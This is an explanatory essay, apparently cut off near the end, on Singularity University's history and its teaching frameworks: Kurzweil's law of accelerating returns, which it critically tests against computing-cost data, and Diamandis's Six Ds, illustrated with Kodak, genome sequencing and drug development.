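# Singularity University's teaching frameworks: the law of accelerating returns and the Six Ds

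## Singularity University and the idea of exponential technology

Singularity University is an American company that sells short courses on emerging technology to executives, entrepreneurs and government officials. It is not an accredited university. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, and Peter Diamandis, a physician known for promoting private space flight, founded it in 2008. Its name comes from the Singularity, Kurzweil's term for a future period, which he dates to 2045, when technology will change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. The courses are based on the idea that many technologies improve exponentially, by a constant factor in each equal period, and that people who expect steady, additive progress will badly misjudge them.

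According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, a technical capability keeps improving because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Diamandis uses the Six Ds to describe how that improvement affects markets and users once a product or industry becomes digital.

### From summer school to executive course

Diamandis got the idea for the school while reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), according to *Singularity University*, a Scientific American post from the week of the launch. Kurzweil announced the school in February 2009 at the TED conference in Long Beach, California. Pete Worden, director of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, helped set it up on the Ames site, and Google was a sponsor, as Pae reported in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*.

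Singularity University's original product was a nine-week summer programme for graduate and postgraduate students, priced at $25,000 each. Students from ten disciplines, including biotechnology, medicine and law, would learn about one another's fields and then look for ways to tackle problems such as hunger or pandemics. The founders planned for about 40 students in the first session and hoped for 120 the next summer. Discover's *At the New Singularity University, Ray Kurzweil Will Train Young Futurists* noted at the time that they also meant to run three-day and ten-day courses for business executives from the start. These courses were a sideline at first but later became the main business.

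The summer programme did well for some years. The 2012 class had 80 students with an average age of 30, and more than 3,000 people applied each year for the 80 places, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. In 2015 Google agreed to pay $1.5 million a year for two years, which made the programme free for students.

Singularity University began as a nonprofit and later became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Rob Nail, its chief executive for most of the 2010s, dates the change to 2012 in the organization's *Singularity and the Global Grand Challenges*. Google ended its support for the summer programme in 2017. The company suspended the programme and dismissed 14 people, and Bloomberg Businessweek suggested in February 2018 that Google's decision had caused the dismissals. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, however,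 Nail (2018) wrote that the company had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign the programme, that Google reduced its funding in light of that decision, and that the 14 had no work to do in the meantime.

The free course did not come back, and by late 2019 its successor cost $30,000 for two three-week stays and a year of online networking, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. Nail was leaving as CEO, and a person familiar with the matter said about 60 jobs were being cut. Bloomberg also mentioned allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination from earlier years. Nail had responded in 2018 that many of the accusations concerned the predecessor organization, and that outside audits had found its employment practices compliant.

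The executive course continued through all this. A week cost $14,500 in 2019. Five days cost $14,900 in 2024, when classes averaged 80 people, according to Singularity University's *Executive Program Speakers*. In April 2026, the price was $15,900 and the average class was 100, according to its *April 2026 Cohort*. The next courses, in May and October 2027, have the same price and a limit of 120 places. The course has more than 15,000 alumni, according to the university's page *The Singularity Executive Program*.

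Singularity University charged $25,000 for nine weeks in 2009 and now charges $15,900 for five days. The audience has changed accordingly. The company reports that 21% of participants come from finance, 18% from consumer businesses, 16% from manufacturing, and 13% each from technology and government.

### What participants learned

The order of instruction has stayed much the same. A student in the summer programme wrote in Big Think that the first step was a change of mindset, in which students learned to think boldly and to grasp the law of accelerating returns intuitively. They then spent a week on the world's core problems with 50 visiting experts. The executive course also begins with exponential growth. In an opening-day session called "Intro to Exponentials", participants learn to recognize exponential patterns and to see why linear thinking leads managers to notice threats and opportunities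 too late. Lectures on particular technologies fill the middle of the week, and the last two days cover strategy. One workshop, "The Monday Problem", deals with what to do back at the office.

Singularity University uses "exponential technology" to mean a technology whose price-performance (how much of a capability a fixed sum buys) it considers to be improving exponentially. In 2009 the subjects were nanotechnology, biotechnology, artificial intelligence and robotics, energy, and space. Recent courses have added quantum computing, self-driving vehicles, mixed reality and blockchain finance, and the company now claims expertise in more than 110 "frontier technologies". Including a technology in a course does not show that it is improving exponentially, or how fast; that requires data on the technology itself.

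Nail's essay sets out the reasoning that connects the subjects. People are "hard-wired to think linearly", he writes, and so they expect the future to extend the present at the present pace. He cites Kurzweil's estimate that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate, where a linear thinker would expect 100. To correct the habit, the company taught several methods:

- forecasting, which means building scenarios over different time horizons;
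- writing stories about a distant future and working backwards from them to a plan;
- looking for convergence, the points where separate technologies or industries meet;
- "moonshots", attempts at a tenfold improvement where a manager would usually aim for 10%;
- designing for abundance, on the assumption that a scarce resource can become plentiful.

Students then applied the methods to what the company calls global grand challenges. The Big Think writer listed eight, and Nail's later list has twelve: energy, environment, water, food, shelter, space, security, governance, learning, health, disaster resilience and prosperity. The company defined an end-state it believed achievable for each one. It also stressed that the problems are connected. Cheap energy makes clean water easier to supply, water makes it easier to end hunger, and less hunger improves security.

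That chain is plausible for energy, where engineers can track the price of a unit of output. It is much weaker for governance or security, which have no obvious price-performance figure. An exponential curve for solar panels does not show how fast a government will improve. Nail himself wrote that human ingenuity, collaboration and intention will determine the outcome, not technology.

There is little public evidence on how well the teaching works. The company reports that more than 92% of attendees found the course helped their personal or professional development, and that more than 80% could apply what they had learned. It also reports that more than 70% said their favourite part was meeting and working with the other participants. These figures measure satisfaction, not whether alumni became better at forecasting technology.

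### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it increases by the same amount in each period, and exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. Thirty steps of one metre take a walker 30 metres, while one metre doubled thirty times is 1,073,741,824 metres, or nearly 27 times round the equator. Most of the growth comes in the last few doublings. Ten doublings make about a kilometre and fifteen make 33 kilometres, while the thirtieth adds as much as the total before it.

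A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every T years reaches y₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. If T is two years, the quantity grows by 41% in the first year. Someone who assumes the same absolute gain every year will forecast roughly a fivefold rise over ten years and about a ninefold rise over twenty, but the actual rises are 32-fold and 1,024-fold. The mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, as Kurzweil (2001) pointed out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

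In Kurzweil's favourite illustration of exponential growth, the inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and double the previous amount on each square after that. The emperor agrees. The amounts grow from spoonfuls to bowls to barrels, and the first 32 squares take about 4 billion grains in total, the yield of one large field. The 33rd square alone needs more than that. All 64 squares take about 18 million trillion grains, which would require rice fields with twice the surface area of the Earth. In one version the emperor goes bankrupt, and in another the inventor is beheaded. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that computer performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which put computers just inside the second half of the board.

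*The Singularity Is Near* has a similar parable, in which lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake. The owner thinks it is safe to go on holiday, and seven doublings later the pads have covered the lake and killed the fish. Kurzweil calls the stage when such a trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve".

The phrase can mislead, because an exponential curve rises by the same factor in each equal period and so has no special bend. The apparent knee moves to the right whenever someone redraws the chart to cover a longer period. The lake does have a threshold, the level of coverage at which the fish die. To forecast when a technology will start to matter, a forecaster needs to know both its doubling time and the level of performance at which people will use it.

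### Logarithmic charts and Moore's law

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes (connected computers) in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years about a decade later. Both rises are fourfold, but on a chart ten centimetres tall that reaches 80 million, the earlier one is less than a tenth of a millimetre high.

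On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiples, so the marks read 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is shrinking, and if it bends downwards, it is lengthening. Large errors look small on this kind of chart. On an axis that runs from one to a trillion, a point that misses the line by a factor of two is only 2.5% of the chart's height away from it.

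In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, used a logarithmic chart to plot the trend now known as Moore's law. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) defines it as the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Moore had only a handful of data points and expected the trend to last at least ten more years. It held for more than fifty. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies the number of transistors by more than 33 million.

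Moore's law is a pattern in what engineers and companies have achieved, and no law of nature guarantees it. It concerns transistor counts, but users care about speed and cost, which have followed similar curves. The computational capacity of computers doubled about every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009, according to figures that Our World in Data cites. Kurzweil prefers to track speed per unit of cost because it also reflects improvements in computer design unrelated to the number of transistors.

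Extending this pattern beyond chips was characteristic of Singularity University. *Hyping the future* (2018), an article from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), summarizes the university's key message that year as the claim that versions of Moore's law apply to a whole range of technologies at once. The claim had real support in 3D printing, which three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Christopher Benson, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee, estimated was improving by 29.4% a year. DW translates this into a doubling about every 2.4 years (it would be 2.7 if the rate compounded once a year).

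But exponential growth can be fast or slow. Savings that earn 3% a year grow exponentially, and they take about 23 years to double. Over two decades they grow 1.8-fold, while a technology that doubles every 2.4 years improves about 320-fold and one that doubles every two years improves 1,024-fold. A manager who knows only that a technology is exponential therefore cannot tell whether it will upset an industry in five years or in fifty.

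### The S-curve

Growth in the real world runs into limits. Kurzweil mentions the standard example of a species, such as rabbits in Australia, that reaches a new habitat and multiplies until food and space run out. Its population follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near a ceiling.

In the simplest mathematical version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has already reached. The quantity grows at 99% of its original rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 50% when it is halfway there. Early data therefore look exponential and are almost useless for estimating the ceiling. Even a ceiling a hundred times higher would allow fewer than seven extra doublings, or about thirteen more years of growth at the pace of Moore's law.

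Kurzweil accepts that growth eventually levels off for any single method of solving a technical problem, which he calls a paradigm. He regards Moore's law as an S-curve, because engineers cannot shrink transistors for ever. He claims that exponential growth continues across the succession of paradigms, with a new method taking over as the old one nears its limit.

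## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the evidence for it

Kurzweil expects one paradigm to follow another because of the law of accelerating returns. His 2001 essay presents it as a general law of evolution that covers both living things and technology. He argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies more capable methods for creating the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially, as do "returns" such as the speed or cost-effectiveness of what the process produces. A successful process also attracts more resources. For example, people spend more on improving computers as computers become better value. This second feedback loop makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, which is called double exponential growth.

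### From two equations to a double exponential

Kurzweil turned the idea into a small mathematical model of computing. The cleaner version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. It uses V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and it starts from two assumptions:

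V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In this model, computing power V is proportional to knowledge W (V = c₁W), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Combining the equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and computing power grows with it, both with the same fixed doubling time.

Kurzweil's data showed doubling times that shrank, so the model needed something more. Kurzweil added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it too grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V, all the computing power that people buy:

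dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential. The growth rate at time t is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), so it rises by the same percentage each year as spending does.

The 2001 essay has the same ingredients but makes an error in the last step, which the 2005 appendix corrects. The essay's final formula is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), and multiplying the exponents gives a single exponent containing t squared. The growth rate therefore rises by an equal amount each year. Growth is faster than exponential but slower than the double exponential growth the essay claims.

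In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers what happens if knowledge, W, grows as dW/dt = W^a. When a is greater than 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date. He rejects that case because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He does not discuss values of a below 1, where existing knowledge still helps produce more, but each addition helps less than the one before. Growth is then slower than exponential. If a is one half, for instance, knowledge eventually grows only with the square of time. Feedback from tools to invention therefore produces exponential growth only if it is strong enough, which the model assumes.

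### Where "20,000 years of progress" comes from

The essay's best-known number follows from Kurzweil's estimate that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If each decade of the 21st century proceeds throughout at the rate it reaches by its end, the first decade produces 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240. The total for the century is 20,460 years.

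However, a rate that doubles over a decade reaches its final value only at the end of that decade. With continuous doubling, the century's total is about 14,800 years of progress. The essay's claim that a century of progress will take only 25 years seems to rest on the same shortcut, counting 20 years of progress from the first decade, 40 from the second, and 40 from five years at eight times the original rate. With continuous doubling, that progress would take 30 years.

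The historian Michael Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that such reasoning soon becomes absurd. He starts with an amount of progress that takes 14 years, then has the same amount take 7 years, then 3.5, until within 27 years all the technological progress of the 20th century fits into eight hours. But Bess halves the time at every step. If the rate of progress doubled each decade, the steps would take 14, 7, 4.7 and 3.5 years, and the fifteenth would still take about a year.

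The doubling itself is the weaker point. Kurzweil infers it from how long major changes took to arrive, which was a century or two around AD 1000 and a few years by 2001. He offers no unit for measuring progress as a whole, although one exists for computing power per dollar.

### The historical data and the fitted curve

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century on a logarithmic chart and found that the line bent upwards. The formula that fits them, in calculations per second per $1,000, is:

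S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10^17 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 8 months |

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether information technology has improved faster than exponentially over the long run. They took six series on data storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, five of which go back to the 19th century, and kept only the points that set a new record. They could reject simple exponential growth in all six because doubling times had shrunk. Kurzweil was right that these technologies had improved faster than the steady exponential growth people commonly assume.

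Nagy and colleagues then compared three faster curves: a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date; two exponentials joined at a break; and Kurzweil's double exponential. The double exponential came third on a score that penalizes extra parameters, but the scores were so close that they could neither confirm it nor rule it out. The curves almost coincide over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards, so a good fit to the 20th century is weak evidence for any particular forecast. The data came from a collection published in 2006, so they don't show what happened after that.

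### Computing power per dollar since 2000

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That matches the book's doubling time of about sixteen months. This growth is very fast, but it is far below the roughly 220,000-fold gain that the fitted curve implies for the same period. Kurzweil now describes the trend since 1939 as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic chart, which is how simple exponential growth looks.

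The book's appendix lists the best machine of each period, from Konrad Zuse's Z2 in 1939 to Google's TPU v5e AI chip in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compared the list with the old forecast and found that the 2023 figure was about 10^14, two orders of magnitude below the predicted 10^16. The forecast had predicted 10^14 for 2016 or 2017.

Newer data show a slower pace. The research group Epoch AI collected prices and sales for 24 AI chips and weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Its *Chip performance per dollar* found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The curve's doubling time of 11 months is well below that range. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling every 2.46 years for graphics processors (GPUs)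 in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

Comparing the levels is harder, because "a calculation" has no fixed meaning. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, and AI developers often accept the lower precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts 32-bit operations, so it understates the performance AI developers get for their money. It also leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling. Even for a single chip, the performance figure depends on which operations are counted. In the comments on *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a defence of Kurzweil's curve, one reader pointed out that a $1,600 graphics card performs about 82 trillion general-purpose operations a second but 660 trillion 8-bit operations in its specialized matrix units.

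Epoch AI adjusts for numerical precision by multiplying each operation by the number of bits it uses, so an 8-bit operation counts as eight. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 of these bit-operations per second. At 8-bit precision, $1,000 therefore bought roughly 1.8 × 10^14 operations per second. Kurzweil's curve gives 10^17 for the start of 2026, about 600 times as many. The best chip in the data, Google's TPU v6e, falls short of the curve by a factor of more than 200.

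Counting 8-bit operations is fair to Kurzweil because his 2001 figures from the year 2000 onwards already assumed neural-network calculations at least 100 times less expensive than conventional ones. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, the average chip would be nearly 80 times below the curve. The main text of the 2005 book is more cautious than its appendix and puts 10^17 in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. To meet even that date, price-performance would have to double about every eight months from now on. If it grew at a steady 49% a year, it would reach 10^26, the curve's figure for 2049, in the 2090s.

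### Better tools and harder problems

The shortfall fits with what economists have found about research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues at Stanford and MIT studied the research effort behind Moore's law, and the science writer Adam Becker reports their 2020 results in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold at a nearly constant rate, but the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold to keep up that rate. Bloom and colleagues also estimated that research effort across the American economy must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily.

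This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 model. If research effort is a proxy for N, an 18-fold increase should have multiplied the growth rate by 18 and cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but the doubling time stayed at about two years.

Kurzweil's fitted curve has the same problem. Its growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2% a year, and in the model spending must also grow at 1.2% a year. The appendix puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that growth rate, the world would have spent some $300 billion on computation in 1905, when the industry consisted of little more than mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Kurzweil's proposed mechanism therefore does not describe the 20th-century data well, although the double exponential itself may.

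Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at Berkeley and a member of Intel's board, explained to Becker that faster computers do not produce the next generation of chips without new creative ideas. She said the complexity of the work also grows exponentially as technology advances.

A defender of the law can answer that it includes growing resources and doesn't assume constant effort, and that buyers did get exponential improvement. Better tools surely helped too, since engineers could not lay out a modern chip by hand, and without design software the effort might have had to grow far more than 18-fold. But this reply changes the forecast, because if problems get harder faster than tools improve, growth depends on adding researchers or money every year and slows when the additions stop. Kurzweil anticipates a way out in *Celebrating* (2020), a collection of earlier essays, where he says acceleration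 continues once technology "takes full control of its own progression".

### What followed the slowdown in chip scaling

The history of computing is good evidence that a new paradigm takes over when an old one reaches its limits. Price-performance kept rising as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil explains the timing by saying that as a paradigm matures, research money flows to its possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in a niche. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors already had an established market in portable radios.

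The next change of technology is a better test, because Kurzweil predicted it. In 2001 he wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would follow, with carbon nanotubes as one candidate. Part of this has happened. Liu told Becker that manufacturers now stack transistors and chips, and that the number of transistors in the most advanced packages still doubles about every two years. But the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations, and the law is about cost. Nanotube computers have not arrived, and Becker sees no obvious replacement for silicon.

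In *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson argues that the handover has taken a different form. He follows the frontier of computation per dollar from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips designed for neural networks. These shifts brought large gains that anyone watching only Intel's processors would have missed. Still, all three are silicon integrated circuits, which Kurzweil counted as a single paradigm. The newer designs get more work out of each transistor by doing fewer kinds of work, and some of the gain comes from lower precision. Gains from lower precision are limited, because halving 32 bits three times already reaches 4, and designers cannot go below one.

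*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* offers another defence, arguing that measurements over a few years capture only one paradigm, perhaps as it flattens, and that extending the current exponential at any time in the past century would have produced too low a forecast. The essay projected roughly a thousandfold improvement between 2023 and 2030, where a simple exponential would give tenfold. A thousandfold gain requires a factor of 2.7 each year, but the measured factor up to the end of 2025 was about 1.5. A new paradigm could still arrive, but a forecast that relies on one needs to specify when, and earlier transitions between paradigms do not establish that.

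Outside computing, the succession sometimes stops. Becker's example is the top speed of human travel, which rose as people moved from horses to steam trains, cars, aircraft and rockets. The crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour in 1969, and no later method of travel has improved much on that.

### Other information technologies

Kurzweil could reply that travel is not an information technology. The 2001 essay applies the law to all technology but claims precise measurements only for information technologies, and in 2005 Kurzweil wrote that "every aspect" of these was growing exponentially. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), checked several of them:

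- Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially.
- Processor clock speed stopped doing so in 2004, although Kurzweil's 2005 book had extended the trend to 2016.
- DRAM, a computer's main memory, had quadrupled in capacity per chip every three years for two decades. From 1998 it only doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once.
- SRAM, the faster memory close to the processor, became cheaper much more slowly after 1990 than before.
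- Hard-disk storage had become exponentially cheaper for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat.

Clock speed is the easiest of these for Kurzweil to explain, because chipmakers switched to putting several processors on one chip and users care about how much computing a dollar buys. Memory and disks are harder to explain, since their price-performance itself slowed. Muehlhauser and Rieber conclude that exponential trends are surprisingly common but not universal, unless one stretches the meaning of "exponential".

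Kurzweil seems to stretch the evidence. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed the exponential trends, Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, the huge improvement in computers since 1967 could not have happened. But Tuomi had not called the growth linear or denied the improvement. A technology can improve a thousandfold without a constant doubling time, and a forecast depends on the doubling time. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* describes the book's charts as a useful wake-up call but suggests that Kurzweil picked the examples that fit his trend.

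### The milestone charts

For evolution as a whole, Kurzweil relies on charts of milestones, from the first life to the computer. Each chart plots how long ago an event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present, and Kurzweil reads this as billions of years of steady acceleration.

Becker thinks the line shows how people remember history. We know many events from the last century, fewer from the one before, and very few from the distant past. A list with events 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago has gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so it produces a straight line whatever happened in between. Becker notes that Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, and that its biological milestones mostly lead to humans, as if humans were the goal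 of evolution.

Kurzweil answers that lists from fifteen different sources show the same trend. This makes deliberate selection unlikely, but their compilers all looked back from nearly the same moment. A better test would be a list written in 1800 or 1900. If Becker is right, its events would cluster towards the year it was written instead.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, accepts Kurzweil's milestones but disputes the curve he drew through them. Kurzweil took one of his series from papers by Theodore Modis. Because Modis published the dates, Korotayev could fit the series exactly. He got a hyperbola in which the number of major shifts per year is about 2 divided by the years remaining until 2029. This gives a rate of one shift per millennium around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov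 points to 2027 instead of 2029.

The fit is extremely close, but Becker's explanation also predicts a close fit, because events that thin out in proportion to their age lie on a hyperbola that ends near the date the list was made. Even if the acceleration is real, a hyperbola doesn't support Kurzweil's forecast. An exponential can in principle continue past any date, but this hyperbola would require infinitely many shifts per year in 2029, so the pattern has to break before then. Korotayev expects the pace of change to slow after that point.

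## Diamandis's Six Ds, stage by stage

The Six Ds start from the assumption that digital technology improves exponentially. Diamandis argues that a product that becomes digital passes through six stages in a fixed order. By the end almost everyone can afford it, and the companies that used to sell it have often lost their business.

### Origin and definitions

In a remark collected by the quotation site Quotewise, Diamandis credits the Six Ds to *Bold*, which he and the writer Steven Kotler published in February 2015. The book supports him, presenting the Six Ds as a framework he has developed to teach people how exponential change unfolds. Wicher (2019), in *Digitization*, a post on Singularity University's own blog, instead credits *Abundance*, the pair's previous book, published in 2012. The chapter in *Bold* borrows from *Abundance* a table of devices that smartphones have replaced, which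 may explain the mix-up.

| Stage | Meaning | What leads to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Digitized | Ones and zeros represent the product or process, so people can copy and share it almost for free | Performance starts to grow with computing power, from a very low level |
| Deceptive | Growth is exponential, but the numbers are so small that each doubling looks like nothing | After enough doublings, the product is good enough to compete |
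| Disruptive | The product creates a new market and disrupts an existing one | Customers stop buying what the digital version does not need, such as film |
| Demonetized | Money drops out of the transaction | The function becomes one more feature of a device people already own |
| Dematerialized | The separate product disappears | Only the cost of the shared device remains, and that falls too |
| Democratized | Costs are so low that nearly everyone can afford the product | (end of the chain) |

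*Bold* calls the Six Ds a chain reaction. Diamandis argues for the early stages and mostly gives examples of the later ones. His argument depends heavily on the first stage, digitization. He writes that anything digitized "hops on Moore's law", and names biology, medicine and manufacturing as examples. Digitizing a product makes the information in it cheap to copy and process, but how much cheaper the whole product becomes depends on how much of its original cost was information.

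Diamandis uses "disruptive" more loosely than Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor who popularized the word in the 1990s. In Christensen's theory, a smaller company with fewer resources starts with customers whom established firms neglect, at the low end of the market or among people who don't yet buy that kind of product. Its product is worse at first by the usual standards, but the company moves upmarket as the product improves. *Bold* uses Uber as a leading example of disruption. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, published the same year, Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald concluded that Uber did not qualify, because it began with ordinary taxi customers and offered them a better service. Christensen's narrower definition helps a manager decide where to look for the next threat, whereas a manager can apply Diamandis's label only once the old market is already in trouble.

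"Demonetized" and "dematerialized" are easy to confuse because smartphones did both at once. A product is demonetized when the user pays little or nothing for it, and dematerialized when the separate object is gone. A free newspaper is demonetized but still made of paper. A music subscription replaces the discs and the player, but the listener still pays every month.

Music also shows that demonetization can reverse. *Bold* says Napster, the file-sharing service, demonetized the industry. According to the industry body IFPI, worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from about $22 billion in 1999 to about $13 billion in 2014, but subscriptions had raised it to $29.6 billion by 2024. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real recovery is smaller.

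The table from *Abundance* lists eleven devices that a phone now replaces, with a combined launch price of $902,809 in 2011 dollars. Two of them, a videoconferencing system and a satellite navigation receiver, both from 1982, account for 96% of that, and hardly any household would have bought either. The other nine, including a video camera, a music player and an encyclopedia, come to about $36,500.

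### Kodak

Diamandis's main example is Eastman Kodak, the American company that dominated photographic film. Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built the first digital camera in 1975. It weighed 8.5 pounds, took 23 seconds to record a 0.01-megapixel black-and-white picture, and stored pictures on a cassette tape. Kodak had 140,000 employees and a market value of $28 billion in 1996, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. Three months later Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing company with 13 employees, for $1 billion. Diamandis calls this kind of reversal "the new Kodak moment".

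In *Bold*, Diamandis writes that Kodak's executives failed because they underestimated exponential growth. A camera resolution that doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 and then to 0.04 megapixels still looks like zero, and the change becomes visible once the resolution passes one megapixel. From there, only twenty doublings produce a millionfold improvement, and thirty produce a billionfold improvement.

Cameras never came close to a billionfold improvement. Resolution rose from 0.01 megapixels to 10 megapixels in consumer cameras around 2006. That thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, or one about every three years, which is slower than Moore's law. A billionfold improvement on one megapixel would be a picture with a quadrillion pixels, which nobody needs. The "whole-number barrier" at one megapixel also exists only because resolution is counted in megapixels, since Sasson's first camera already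 recorded 10,000 pixels. The important threshold was the resolution at which ordinary customers would give up film.

Sasson had estimated that. When executives asked in 1976 how long film had, he guessed that two million pixels would satisfy the average customer and used Moore's law to calculate that this would take fifteen to twenty years. Reaching two million pixels required a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings, so he was assuming one doubling every two to two and a half years. Two-megapixel consumer cameras went on sale around 1999. His forecast was a few years too early, but he plainly understood exponential growth.

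Kodak's management had another warning in 1981, when Vincent Barabba, its head of market intelligence, concluded that digital photography could replace film and that the company had roughly ten years to prepare. The company did prepare to some extent. It spent billions on digital imaging, bought the photo-sharing site Ofoto in 2001, and led the American market for digital cameras in 2005. In *Kodak's Downfall Wasn't About Technology* (2016), the innovation consultant Scott Anthony argues that the company went wrong by using Ofoto to persuade people to print more pictures. Kodak sold the site for less than $25 million in the same month that Facebook bought Instagram.

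Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business before he became a professor at Harvard, puts more weight on the economics of the industry. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016), he points out that colour film was so hard to make that few companies could do it, which kept profits high. But any electronics firm could build a digital camera from widely available parts, so Kodak could win a large share of that market and still earn very little. Its Japanese rival Fujifilm faced the same collapse in film sales and survived by applying its chemical expertise to other products, such as films for flat-screen displays.

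Kodak did go through the stages, but understanding doubling better would probably not have saved it. Its executives needed a profitable business to move into, and the Six Ds do not identify one.

The later stages match what happened well, though the dates in *Bold* are inaccurate. Diamandis writes that the camera market no longer existed by 2008, a year after the first iPhone. Manufacturers shipped about 120 million digital cameras in 2008. Sales peaked in 2010, then fell to about 8.5 million in 2024, according to the Japanese camera makers' association CIPA. Most people who stopped buying cameras now take pictures with their phones.

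### Genomes, drugs, solar panels and taxi rides

A photograph is almost entirely information, so photography fits the Six Ds unusually well. Industries that depend more on chemistry, labour or hardware are a harder test of the framework.

Genome sequencing fits the exponential pattern overall, but its cost has fallen in bursts, as new chemistry and new machines arrived. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022. The cost halved every 14 months on average, faster than Moore's law. It fell about 340-fold between late 2007 and early 2011, when laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, but only about 2.4-fold between late 2015 and May 2022. In 2024 the American company Ultima Genomics began selling a machine for which it advertised a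 $100 genome.

Drugs remained expensive to develop even after DNA sequencing became cheap. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this pattern Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Over part of the same period, chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. The causes Scannell's team proposed include two that more computing power does little to address: regulators ask for more evidence after each failure, and new drugs have to beat a growing stock of good, cheap old ones.

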